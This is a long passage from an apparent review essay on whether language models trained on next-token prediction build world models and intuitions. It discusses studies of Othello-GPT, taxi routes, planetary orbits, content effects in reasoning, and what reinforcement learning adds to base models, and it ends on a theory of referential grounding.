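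Readers of the report objected that a normal program for checking Othello moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a computer ran these checks all at once, as a transformer does, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. One reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If so, the list might still count as an algorithm.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the network consists of such rules. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using at most four successive questions about the board. The trees were a good fit for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

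The team then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern. In positions where that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value 34% of the time. The same drop occurred only 8% of the time when a different pattern made the move legal. Both figures exclude the squares around the center, where the neurons overlap more. So the neurons do what the trees describe, but in most cases other parts of the network keep the move fairly probable.

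Language models may do arithmetic in a similar way. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do sums with a bag of heuristics. Suppose a model has to add 38 and 45. One rule might favor answers in the eighties when both numbers are near 40, and another might favor answers ending in 3 when the last digits are 8 and 5. Together they pick out 83, though neither rule adds the two numbers. For 36 + 42, the same kind of rules would favor 88, and the model would need further rules to get 78.

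### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The strongest evidence that decoding is not enough comes from a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each route as a sequence that gave the start, the destination and then a compass direction for every step, such as "east" or "north". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

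The team trained transformers with 89 million or 1.5 billion parameters on three kinds of routes: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. For pairs of places not in the training data, 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

To test consistency, the team compared two sequences at a time and checked which continuations the model accepted after each. The model counted as accepting a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1%. If both sequences led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the intersection or destination differed, it should accept some continuations after one sequence but not the other.

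| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation treated alike | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with changed street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The last two columns show that all three models often treated the same situation differently depending on how the taxi had got there, even though the first two measures suggest that they had learned the city's layout.

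Some of the low scores may come from the training data rather than from an inaccurate internal map. A model that represented every street correctly, and had also learned that taxis take the shortest route, would give little probability to legal but wasteful turns, which would lower its score on the test for real differences. When street lengths are changed, the route so far also contains clues about which streets are currently slow, so a perfect predictor might treat two taxis at the same intersection differently. Neither point obviously explains why the model trained on random walks passed only half of the comparisons.

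Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. The reconstructed map included streets labeled northwest that ran east, and many that would have to pass over other streets. The model's mistakes were worse than occasional slips, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

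The problem had practical effects. In one experiment, the team replaced some of each model's turns with other legal turns, as if the driver had met a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk model, which had done better on the consistency test, still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of the turns were detours.

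The two versions of Othello-GPT performed differently on the same tests. The version trained on random games did well on consistency, and detours hardly affected it. The version trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as there were detours. Random games cover many more unusual positions than expert play, but the random set was also nearly 180 times as large, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the variety mattered.

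### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested transfer by asking whether a network that learned to predict planetary orbits would arrive at anything like Newton's law of gravity. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also applies to many other problems.

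A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a star. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 intervals, so every position became a pair of tokens. The model learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not trained on. It was then trained further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

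The predicted forces were poor. A program searched for the formula that best described them and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

This comparison is slightly unfair. When a star is far heavier than its planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so no network could infer that mass from the positions. To reduce the problem, the team included two true forces from each test sequence in the further training, and only the distance varied within a sequence. They also repeated the main transfer test with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the results were still poor.

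Researchers tested transfer in Othello by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and training the network further on 100 examples. A network that generalizes by board should give the same label to all move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer pre-trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without pre-training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the pre-training had not helped.

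The pre-trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which is consistent with the fragility that Rofin and colleagues traced to the training gradients.

Other results in the same paper favor prediction more. When the new task was to say whether the board had more black or white discs, the pre-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The pre-trained transformer also did better on two other questions about the board. Random labels strictly test whether a network generalizes by the exact board. The results on these questions show that what it learned from predicting moves can still be very useful for new tasks, so Othello networks pass the transfer test, but only in part.

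In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure on orbits to how the experiment represented space, which it divided into intervals with a token for each. Before training, the tokens for neighboring intervals are no more alike than those for opposite sides of the solar system, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. The original network had learned this only roughly. In a simpler test with waves, the team found that with twice as many intervals, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good spatial map.

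They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. This network predicted orbits well, but what it represented depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, probes could read the force better than the shape.

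Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because the next one is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration due to gravity. With two positions, the network can't fit an ellipse reliably, so it has to calculate something like a. With 100, it can fit the curve and continue it, and this gave more accurate long-range predictions.

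A lower prediction error thus favored Kepler's description over Newton's. An ellipse accurately describes the orbit, so it is hardly a shortcut in the way that guessing the least likely suspect in a detective novel is. But it would help little in predicting the motion of, say, three stars of similar mass. Liu and colleagues' evidence also comes only from probes, and their task was easier than the original because every star had the same mass. Their network predicted coordinates as numbers, so it was no longer a next-token predictor.

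### Tests on large language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks that researchers trained for these experiments. Large language models train on far more varied text, and usually also on instructions and checked answers, so they might do better or worse.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested eight large language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A statement such as "A is in seat 1" rules out some arrangements, and different sets of statements can leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which statements could be added to each. It scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating such sets alike, and the highest score among the eight models was 0.53.

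Their 2025 study included a small test of three reasoning models from that year, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called these values "outcomes" without saying they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, though newer models may do better. Since Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, the test measured whether they would recognize when to apply it.

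More recently, *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could keep a fictional world running. The models had to turn story events into correct changes to a record of the world, or predict what would happen next from incomplete information. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers provided less of the world's structure in advance, and all eight did worst at checking causal relations. These results are evidence about the consistency of what the models write, but they don't show what the models' activations represent.

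*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that failures of this kind come from the training objective, because next-token prediction models observations rather than the states behind them. In its experiment, language models sometimes chose invalid actions or lost track of the state, while a system with an explicit simulator planned more reliably from the same written rules. The paper warns against generalizing from this result. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest form of the argument, since it was trained only on observations and still tracks the board.

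### The world or people's descriptions of it

A list of Othello moves determines the board, but text about the real world, such as a travel guide, gives only a partial and possibly mistaken account of what it describes. A model could therefore learn a great deal about how people write about places without building anything like a map.

Early studies of models trained on ordinary text seemed to find internal maps of things the text describes. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the activations for color words in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, were arranged somewhat like a standard three-dimensional color space. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later used probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of larger language models.

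*World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the tests on places and dates with a much simpler method, static word embeddings. These assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, regardless of the sentence it is in. The embeddings reproduced much of the original result. For example, a town that often appears near French words is probably in France, which is enough to estimate its location roughly.

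The language models did better than the static embeddings on several tasks. Where the paper could examine this advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and much less from ordering them correctly within a country or century. Much of the rest came from identifying which person or place a name referred to. When the static embeddings had separate entries for people and places with the same name, they matched Pythia-2.8B on the coordinates of places and Llama-2-7B on years of death. Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence of an internal map in these two models, which are fairly small by current standards.

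Better evidence would come from cases where a map and word associations lead to different answers. Reno, Nevada, is farther west than Los Angeles, although Nevada is east of California and people usually associate Los Angeles with the west coast. A model that relied on such associations would put Reno to the east. A well-known example like this may appear in the training text, so researchers would need many pairs of obscure towns.

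Researchers could also invent a town and give the model its distances from three real cities. Those distances fix the town's location on a map, and so its distance from a fourth city, which no text could have stated. If the model wrote out the calculation, a correct answer would show that it had information about where the real cities were, but not that its activations contained a map. To test for a map, researchers could change the activations that represent the town's location and check whether the model's answers about the town's distances, neighbors and time zone all changed to match.

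Even a model that passed these tests would still depend on the accuracy of its sources. Charts showed Sandy Island in the Coral Sea for about a century, until an Australian research ship sailed to its position in 2012 and found only open water. A model trained on everything written before then would probably have put the island on its map, as would a geographer using the same charts.

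## Whether prediction yields intuition, and whether it yields more

Writers record judgments as well as facts. A chess commentator calls a position uncomfortable without working out a line of play, and a nurse's memoir describes a patient who looked wrong hours before any test showed why. Sun argues that a model trained on enough text can acquire something comparable to human intuition. He also argues that language models have only implicit processes of this kind. That claim is harder to defend now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

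### From repeated experience to intuition

By intuition, Sun means understanding without explicit reasoning, whether it comes at once or slowly. His argument runs as follows:

1. People can put at least part of an intuition into words. One sentence may not capture it, but a vast number of sentences from different sources may do so together.
2. People often gain intuition through repeated experience, from which they pick up statistical patterns without noticing.
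3. Training on a vast amount of text is also repeated experience, and the gradual adjustment of the parameters lets the model apply what it learns to new cases.
4. A model that learns to predict text can therefore acquire intuitions somewhat comparable to those of people, on a wide range of subjects.

The claim that many sentences together can convey what one sentence can't is plausible. Few people write down how full a cup can be before it spills on the stairs, but stories mention half-full cups, slow steps and wet carpets. Sun accepts, however, that the process leading to an intuition often can't be put into words. The memoir may record the nurse's judgment without the signs that led to it. A model then has to rely on other clues that accompany the same judgment in text, and these may not be the clues that matter in a hospital.

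According to figures Nolfi cites, a child has heard 30 to 110 million words by age ten, while GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion, at least 1,800 times as many. The amount of experience is therefore not the obstacle, but the kind of experience is different. A tennis player sees where each ball lands and can try another stroke, while a model in pre-training never acts and learns only which token came next.

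Some critics object that intuition gained from text differs fundamentally from intuition gained in the real world. Sun replies that this separates language from the world without justification. In Sun's view, a person's world consists of sensory, motor, linguistic and other experiences, which are entangled and often mirror each other, so a person can gain intuition from any of them.

This reply shows that text can be a source of intuition, but not that it can replace other sources. The reply is strongest where different kinds of experience mirror each other. Nolfi cites a study in which people who cannot see colors associated them with the same emotions as sighted people did, presumably because they had learned the associations from language. But he also cites evidence that language models were less sensitive than people to which actions an object allows. GPT-3 made human-like choices when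 a text described the probability of each outcome, but behaved differently when it had to infer the probabilities from a series of observations. These results come from early models, but they suggest that text teaches some intuitions much better than others.

Sun also sees a resemblance in how people and models produce answers. People with an intuition often consider only the most probable inference and put it into words without planning the sentence. The comparison looks weaker on planning, because Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyme before writing the line.

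### Reasoning that depends on the subject

Sun cites as evidence an early version of a study of content effects, which occur when the subject of a logic problem influences the answer even though only the problem's form should matter. In the final version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues compared people with five language models on three kinds of newly written problems.

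The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", where the logical answer contradicts common knowledge. The second was to judge whether a conclusion followed from two statements. For example, "All students read" and "Some people who read also write essays" do not imply that some students write essays, but people often accept the argument because the conclusion is true. They are less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors.

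The Wason selection task was the hardest. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. Many people turn over the D and the 3 instead. In an earlier study, fewer than half of the answers from academic mathematicians and mathematics students were right. People often do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol.

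On the easy sentences, content had no detectable effect on accuracy. On the arguments, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. On the card task, people did no better than chance overall, though the slowest 15% beat chance when the rule was realistic. The models were generally more accurate than people. They did better with realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five.

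Three of the five models that Lampinen and colleagues tested were base models, and the two instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference from them. This is good evidence that pre-training alone can produce content effects. It is less clear that these effects amount to intuition. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Models may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text, or they may rely on what is believable because most text describes believable situations. The second is closer to learning from experience. One could test it by training a model on realistic text with all the faulty reasoning removed. If the content effects remained, they could not be the result of copying mistakes.

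The wrong answers on the card task are some evidence against simple copying. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, while models did this less often and more often chose a card like the F, which cannot break the rule. However, the pattern of the models' errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers.

### Fast answers to trick questions

Psychologists also study intuition with problems that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. For example, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, but many people say 30. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) introduced 150 problems of this type and 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. The researchers gave these tasks to a series of OpenAI models and small samples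 of them to 455 people.

| | Problems: correct | Problems: tempting wrong answer | False assumptions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The smallest early models mostly gave irrelevant or otherwise wrong answers. Larger ones understood the problems well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answer, and the ChatGPT models mostly avoided that error.

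ChatGPT-3.5 included written reasoning in nearly all its answers, but this does not explain most of the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95% to 88%. They conclude that these models had well-developed intuitions.

After seven solved examples about doubling, the accuracy of GPT-3-davinci-003 on similar problems rose from 12% to 92%. But the model could have improved without understanding doubling, because a simple shortcut, subtracting one from the total, solves every problem of this type. Asking when the bats had filled a quarter of the cave would help distinguish understanding from the shortcut, because the right answer is 58 days and the shortcut gives 59. Hagendorff and colleagues accept that the ChatGPT models may have trained on many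 similar problems. They think this is less likely to explain the results on the questions with false assumptions, which vary much more.

These results are also weak evidence about next-token prediction alone. OpenAI had used human feedback in post-training since text-davinci-002, so even the model that fell for 80% of the traps was not a base model. Since ChatGPT-3.5 was a version of text-davinci-003 tuned for conversation, greater size probably doesn't explain the improvement. Some part of its further training more likely caused it, but OpenAI published too little for the researchers to say which.

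### Predicting the results of experiments

A test based directly on next-token probabilities gives better evidence. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each. The second version kept the background and methods but changed the result, such as a decrease in a brain region's activity instead of an increase.

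Each of the 171 neuroscientists tried to pick the real summary in about six of the 200 pairs. For the models, the researchers calculated the average loss per token on each version and counted the one with the lower loss as the model's choice, so the models did not have to answer a question. Guessing would give 50%. The experts were right 63.4% of the time, and the 20% who rated their own expertise highest on a given item were right 66.2% of the time. The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the experts.

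Luo and colleagues checked several other explanations. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences that differed, so they must have used the background and methods rather than only spotting clumsy edits. The team found no sign in a standard test that the models had memorized the summaries. They also trained a fairly small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that did not include the test items, and it still beat the experts.

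This comes close to what Sun describes. The models did not write out any reasoning, and Luo and colleagues suspect that doing so would not help, because the evidence is many weak, noisy signals from different parts of the field. Base models did 2 to 4 percentage points better than versions tuned for conversation, so the ability did not depend on post-training.

But the models don't seem to have acquired the intuitions of neuroscientists. The difficulty of items for a model and for the experts had an average correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. If the models had mainly absorbed expert judgment from the text, we would expect a closer match with the experts. They probably learned patterns in the findings themselves, which goes beyond Sun's idea that text contains human intuition. Those patterns may concern publication as well as the brain, since a model that had learned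 which results journals tend to publish would also do well on this test.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth the effort. It sounds like a form of intuition, and the best models now do well on part of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing data for pre-training. The model being tested could only design experiments and interpret their results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, so a model that programmed well but had poor judgment would gain little advantage.

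The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. A model that took 20 hours to reach the expert's 40-hour score counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

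The experts still had some better habits. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Real research also seldom comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', who had known the method. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant.

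This test, unlike Luo and colleagues', doesn't isolate intuition. The recent models were post-trained systems that could reason at any length between experiments, and Opus 5.0 became more efficient when it wrote more. In one version, the researchers made it keep thinking until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. In that version, it often wrote numerical predictions in advance and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Sun's definition of intuition excludes this kind of explicit reasoning.

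Judging proposals before anyone has run an experiment still seems harder for models. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs with clear preferences. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and several other strong models did little better than chance. At low reasoning effort, Fable 5 agreed with 48%. Written reasoning may therefore have helped even here, though the difference is uncertain with so few pairs. Agreement is also a weaker standard than results, because a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right.

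### Only implicit processes?

Sun goes further and says that we need not assume language models have anything more than implicit processes. People can handle symbols and structure to a limited extent without explicit reasoning, and the models available when he wrote had similarly limited abilities. In his view, full reasoning with rules requires a separate explicit system. He therefore proposes combining language models with Clarion, his model of the human mind, in which a symbolic level guides and corrects an intuitive one.

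In this scheme, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning is guidance from outside. Sun describes a model that failed to work out how to plant four trees at equal distances from one another in three-dimensional space. When the prompt added that the task had a simple solution and asked for an answer in fewer than 30 words, the model correctly placed the trees at the corners of a tetrahedron. The added words contained no geometry, so the solution must have come from the model, although Sun takes the example as a sign of how much explicit guidance matters.

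Reasoning models supply much of this guidance themselves. They break a problem into parts, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail, without a person prompting them each time. In the shell game, for example, a model may be unable to follow twenty swaps in one run of the network, but it can use the text as working memory, writing down the coin's position after each swap so that it only has to work out one swap at a time.

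Lampinen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the card task. A strong model's performance depended heavily on content until the prompt included worked examples of the reasoning. The model then became fairly accurate even when the rule was arbitrary or used nonsense words. A single network can thus behave in both the fast and slow ways that psychologists attribute to two systems. Antikythera's *Generality* proposes that people may also have one predictive system that can work in a single step or in many.

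Sun could reply that each run of the network still produces a token without explicit reasoning, and that the explicit part is in the text. This defends his claim about a single run, but people use reasoning models as systems that run thousands of times on their own output. Such systems do more than Sun's account allows, without a separate symbolic component. A component like Clarion might still make them more reliable, even if reasoning doesn't require it.

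### Whether models can exceed the people who wrote the text

Nolfi proposes a different limit. He expects language models to acquire only the skills of the people who wrote the training text. People have shaped language with their own abilities, so human abilities should be enough to understand it, and training on it should not produce "alien" ones. He still allows for superhuman performance, because a model can combine the skills of many people and process long texts without forgetting the beginning. As a precedent, he cites a network that learned many Atari games by imitating a separate specialist program for each one, and then outperformed some of the specialists.

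This argument is weakest where it moves from understanding a text to predicting it, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happens. To predict their results section from the methods, a model has to work out how the experiment will end, which the scientists themselves may not have been able to do. Cao and Vempala's example of a text that lists the prime factors of a large number is more extreme.

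The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, though this doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it. But Luo and colleagues' test is very similar to Yudkowsky's example, and even models with 7 billion parameters did better on it than experts. Nolfi could count this as superhuman performance at a human skill, since neuroscientists also predict results, but less accurately.

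Mathematics now provides stronger cases. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Erdős had proposed in 1946 that, for a given number of points in a plane, the most pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture said that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's slopes, is a nonzero constant. One can check a proposed counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted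 that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

No one who wrote the training text had solved these problems, so language models' results are not limited to what those writers knew. These results also undermine Sun's argument that models' symbolic abilities are too limited to require more than implicit processes. Whether they refute Nolfi depends on what counts as a new ability. Mathematicians also construct counterexamples, and he could say that the models did the same thing better. But he gives no test for telling a new ability from an exceptional use of a familiar one, which makes the limit he proposes hard to refute.

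Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure something similar by sorting 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known methods. Some changed a known component, but none introduced a component that was new to the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no such invention in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, and only 8% changed a known component, so the models' lack of inventions is weak evidence for Nolfi's view. Forty hours of computing on one chip may be too little to make invention worthwhile.

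Nolfi's claim might also not apply to the mathematical results. He contrasts language models, which learn passively from text, with AlphaZero, a program that discovered Go strategies unknown to people by playing against itself. He does not expect systems that learn by trial and error to have the same ceiling as language models. Today's reasoning models also learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning on checked answers, so whether his claim covers them depends on how much this later training adds.

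### What reinforcement learning adds

The most influential test of this question compares how often a model succeeds when it gets one attempt and when it gets many. The measure, called pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving the problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

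If p = 0.02, a model has a 2% chance of solving the problem in one attempt and a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise the score on single attempts while lowering the score over many attempts. The table below gives an invented example with two problems.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
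|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

After training, the model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it has nearly lost the ability to solve problem B, which the base model would almost certainly have solved at some point.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In a separate experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the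 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The programming results are even harder to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

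They also checked whether the reasoning was new. On two competition problems, the base model gave the solutions of the model trained with reinforcement learning high probabilities, in the range of the answers it was most likely to write on its own. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mainly made existing solutions more frequent, though two problems are a very small sample. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning improved its performance however many attempts it was allowed, so it seems to have learned solutions that it could not find before.

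Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time. They suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. In the mathematics tests, reinforcement learning started from base models, but in some other tests it started from models that had already been instruction-tuned or had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Even a recent base model may have trained on worked solutions prepared for that purpose, as the data for K2 and Olmo 3 show. So if a model could already produce a solution before reinforcement learning, it did not necessarily learn to do so by predicting ordinary text.

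Reinforcement learning might be unable to go beyond the base model because many methods learn only by comparing several attempts at the same problem. They make attempts that score above the average more likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that methods of this family cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But a language model gives nearly every sequence some probability, so a model that seems never to produce a correct answer usually produces one too rarely for sampling to find.

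Later experiments suggest that the boundary can move. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to solve a meaningful fraction of them but lost the ability to solve some others. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new problems. Training only on a group of very hard problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on problems in a suitable order can take a model beyond its base.

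Some of the newly solved problems may be due to luck. If the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, and it would solve the problem in a second set of 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The gain is evidence of learning only if it is larger than what the base model would achieve by trying again.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Reinforcement learning may improve only steps that a model can already perform, but this can make long solutions practical for the first time. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts have less than a 0.4% chance of success. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, without teaching the model any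 new kind of step, it will complete the proof 36% of the time.

In this example, training has added a capacity, if a capacity means something a model can do reliably. Yue and colleagues use the word more broadly, for anything the model gets right at least once in many attempts. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference. A model that includes the right diagnosis somewhere in 256 answers doesn't help a patient much unless someone can tell which answer is right. The broader definition is more useful in programming, where tests can identify the right answer automatically.

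The survey suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how difficult the problem is for the base model. If the model already solves the problem sometimes, training mainly makes it choose the right solution more often. If the problem is near the edge of what the model can do, the same training may produce new behavior.

The newest evidence comes from November 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concludes that reinforcement learning on checked answers improves behavior by changing the final output distribution, without reshaping the model's internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. This supports Yue and colleagues' view that pre-training supplies most of what the later training uses. It does not rule out new capacities, since a model could complete the 50-step proof by choosing better among steps it already represents. The finding also covers only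 representations of arithmetic errors, which would not show whether a model that works for hours on an open problem in mathematics has learned other things from trial and error, such as when to give up on an approach.

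## When a learned capacity counts as a model's function

A language model can state facts without having the function of stating them. Similarly, a doctor can learn about a heart's valves from its sound, but a heart that pumped well in silence would not be defective, because informing doctors is not its function. This distinction affects whether a model's false statement counts as a malfunction.

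Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". If part of the model has the function of tracking which cities are capitals, that part has failed, as a heart fails in cardiac arrest, and the false answer is the model's own error. If the model's only function is to predict text, perhaps nothing in it has failed. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital and some write it down, so "Sydney" can be a reasonable prediction. The answer would still be false, but it would fall short only of the user's standard.

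In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models have functions whose success depends on the world. They do not claim that models understand language or have any conception of truth. In their sense, a model can make an error without knowing anything, as a nerve cell in the visual pathway can.

### How an internal state can be about something

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more characters and none leads to a dog or a tree. A language model computes with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but the same problem seems to apply.

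Coelho Mollo and Millière call the missing connection referential grounding. It links a representation to the thing it represents, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are linked to the city. Researchers also use "grounding" for links from a word to sensory images, other words, another speaker's use of the word, or a database entry. Those links connect one representation to another, so they don't explain how any representation connects to the world.

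The argument that language models can have referential grounding runs as follows:

1. Some internal states of a model carry information about the world, because people in contact with the world wrote its training text.
2. Training selected some of these states because they carry that information, and the model uses them to produce its output.
3. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, selection kept it for that reason, and the system uses it accordingly.
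4. So some of the model's states are about the world, and so is the text that they help to produce.

The third premise comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a mental state means by what it has the function of doing. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake. Certain neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges in front of the animal, and their firing can be mistaken. In the Kanizsa illusion, a few notched discs make people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there, and these neurons fire although there is no edge. This counts as an error because evolution kept the neurons for detecting real edges, and that history of selection sets the standard for when they should fire.

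Few people would dispute the first premise. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because other people have told us about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in this chain of communication, although a model, unlike a person, depends on the chain for everything. They add that even word order can mirror the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered").

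The first premise is easy to satisfy because every effect carries information about its cause. An activation pattern that no later layer uses can carry information about Europe and still be a by-product. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second premise.

### Tuning for factual accuracy

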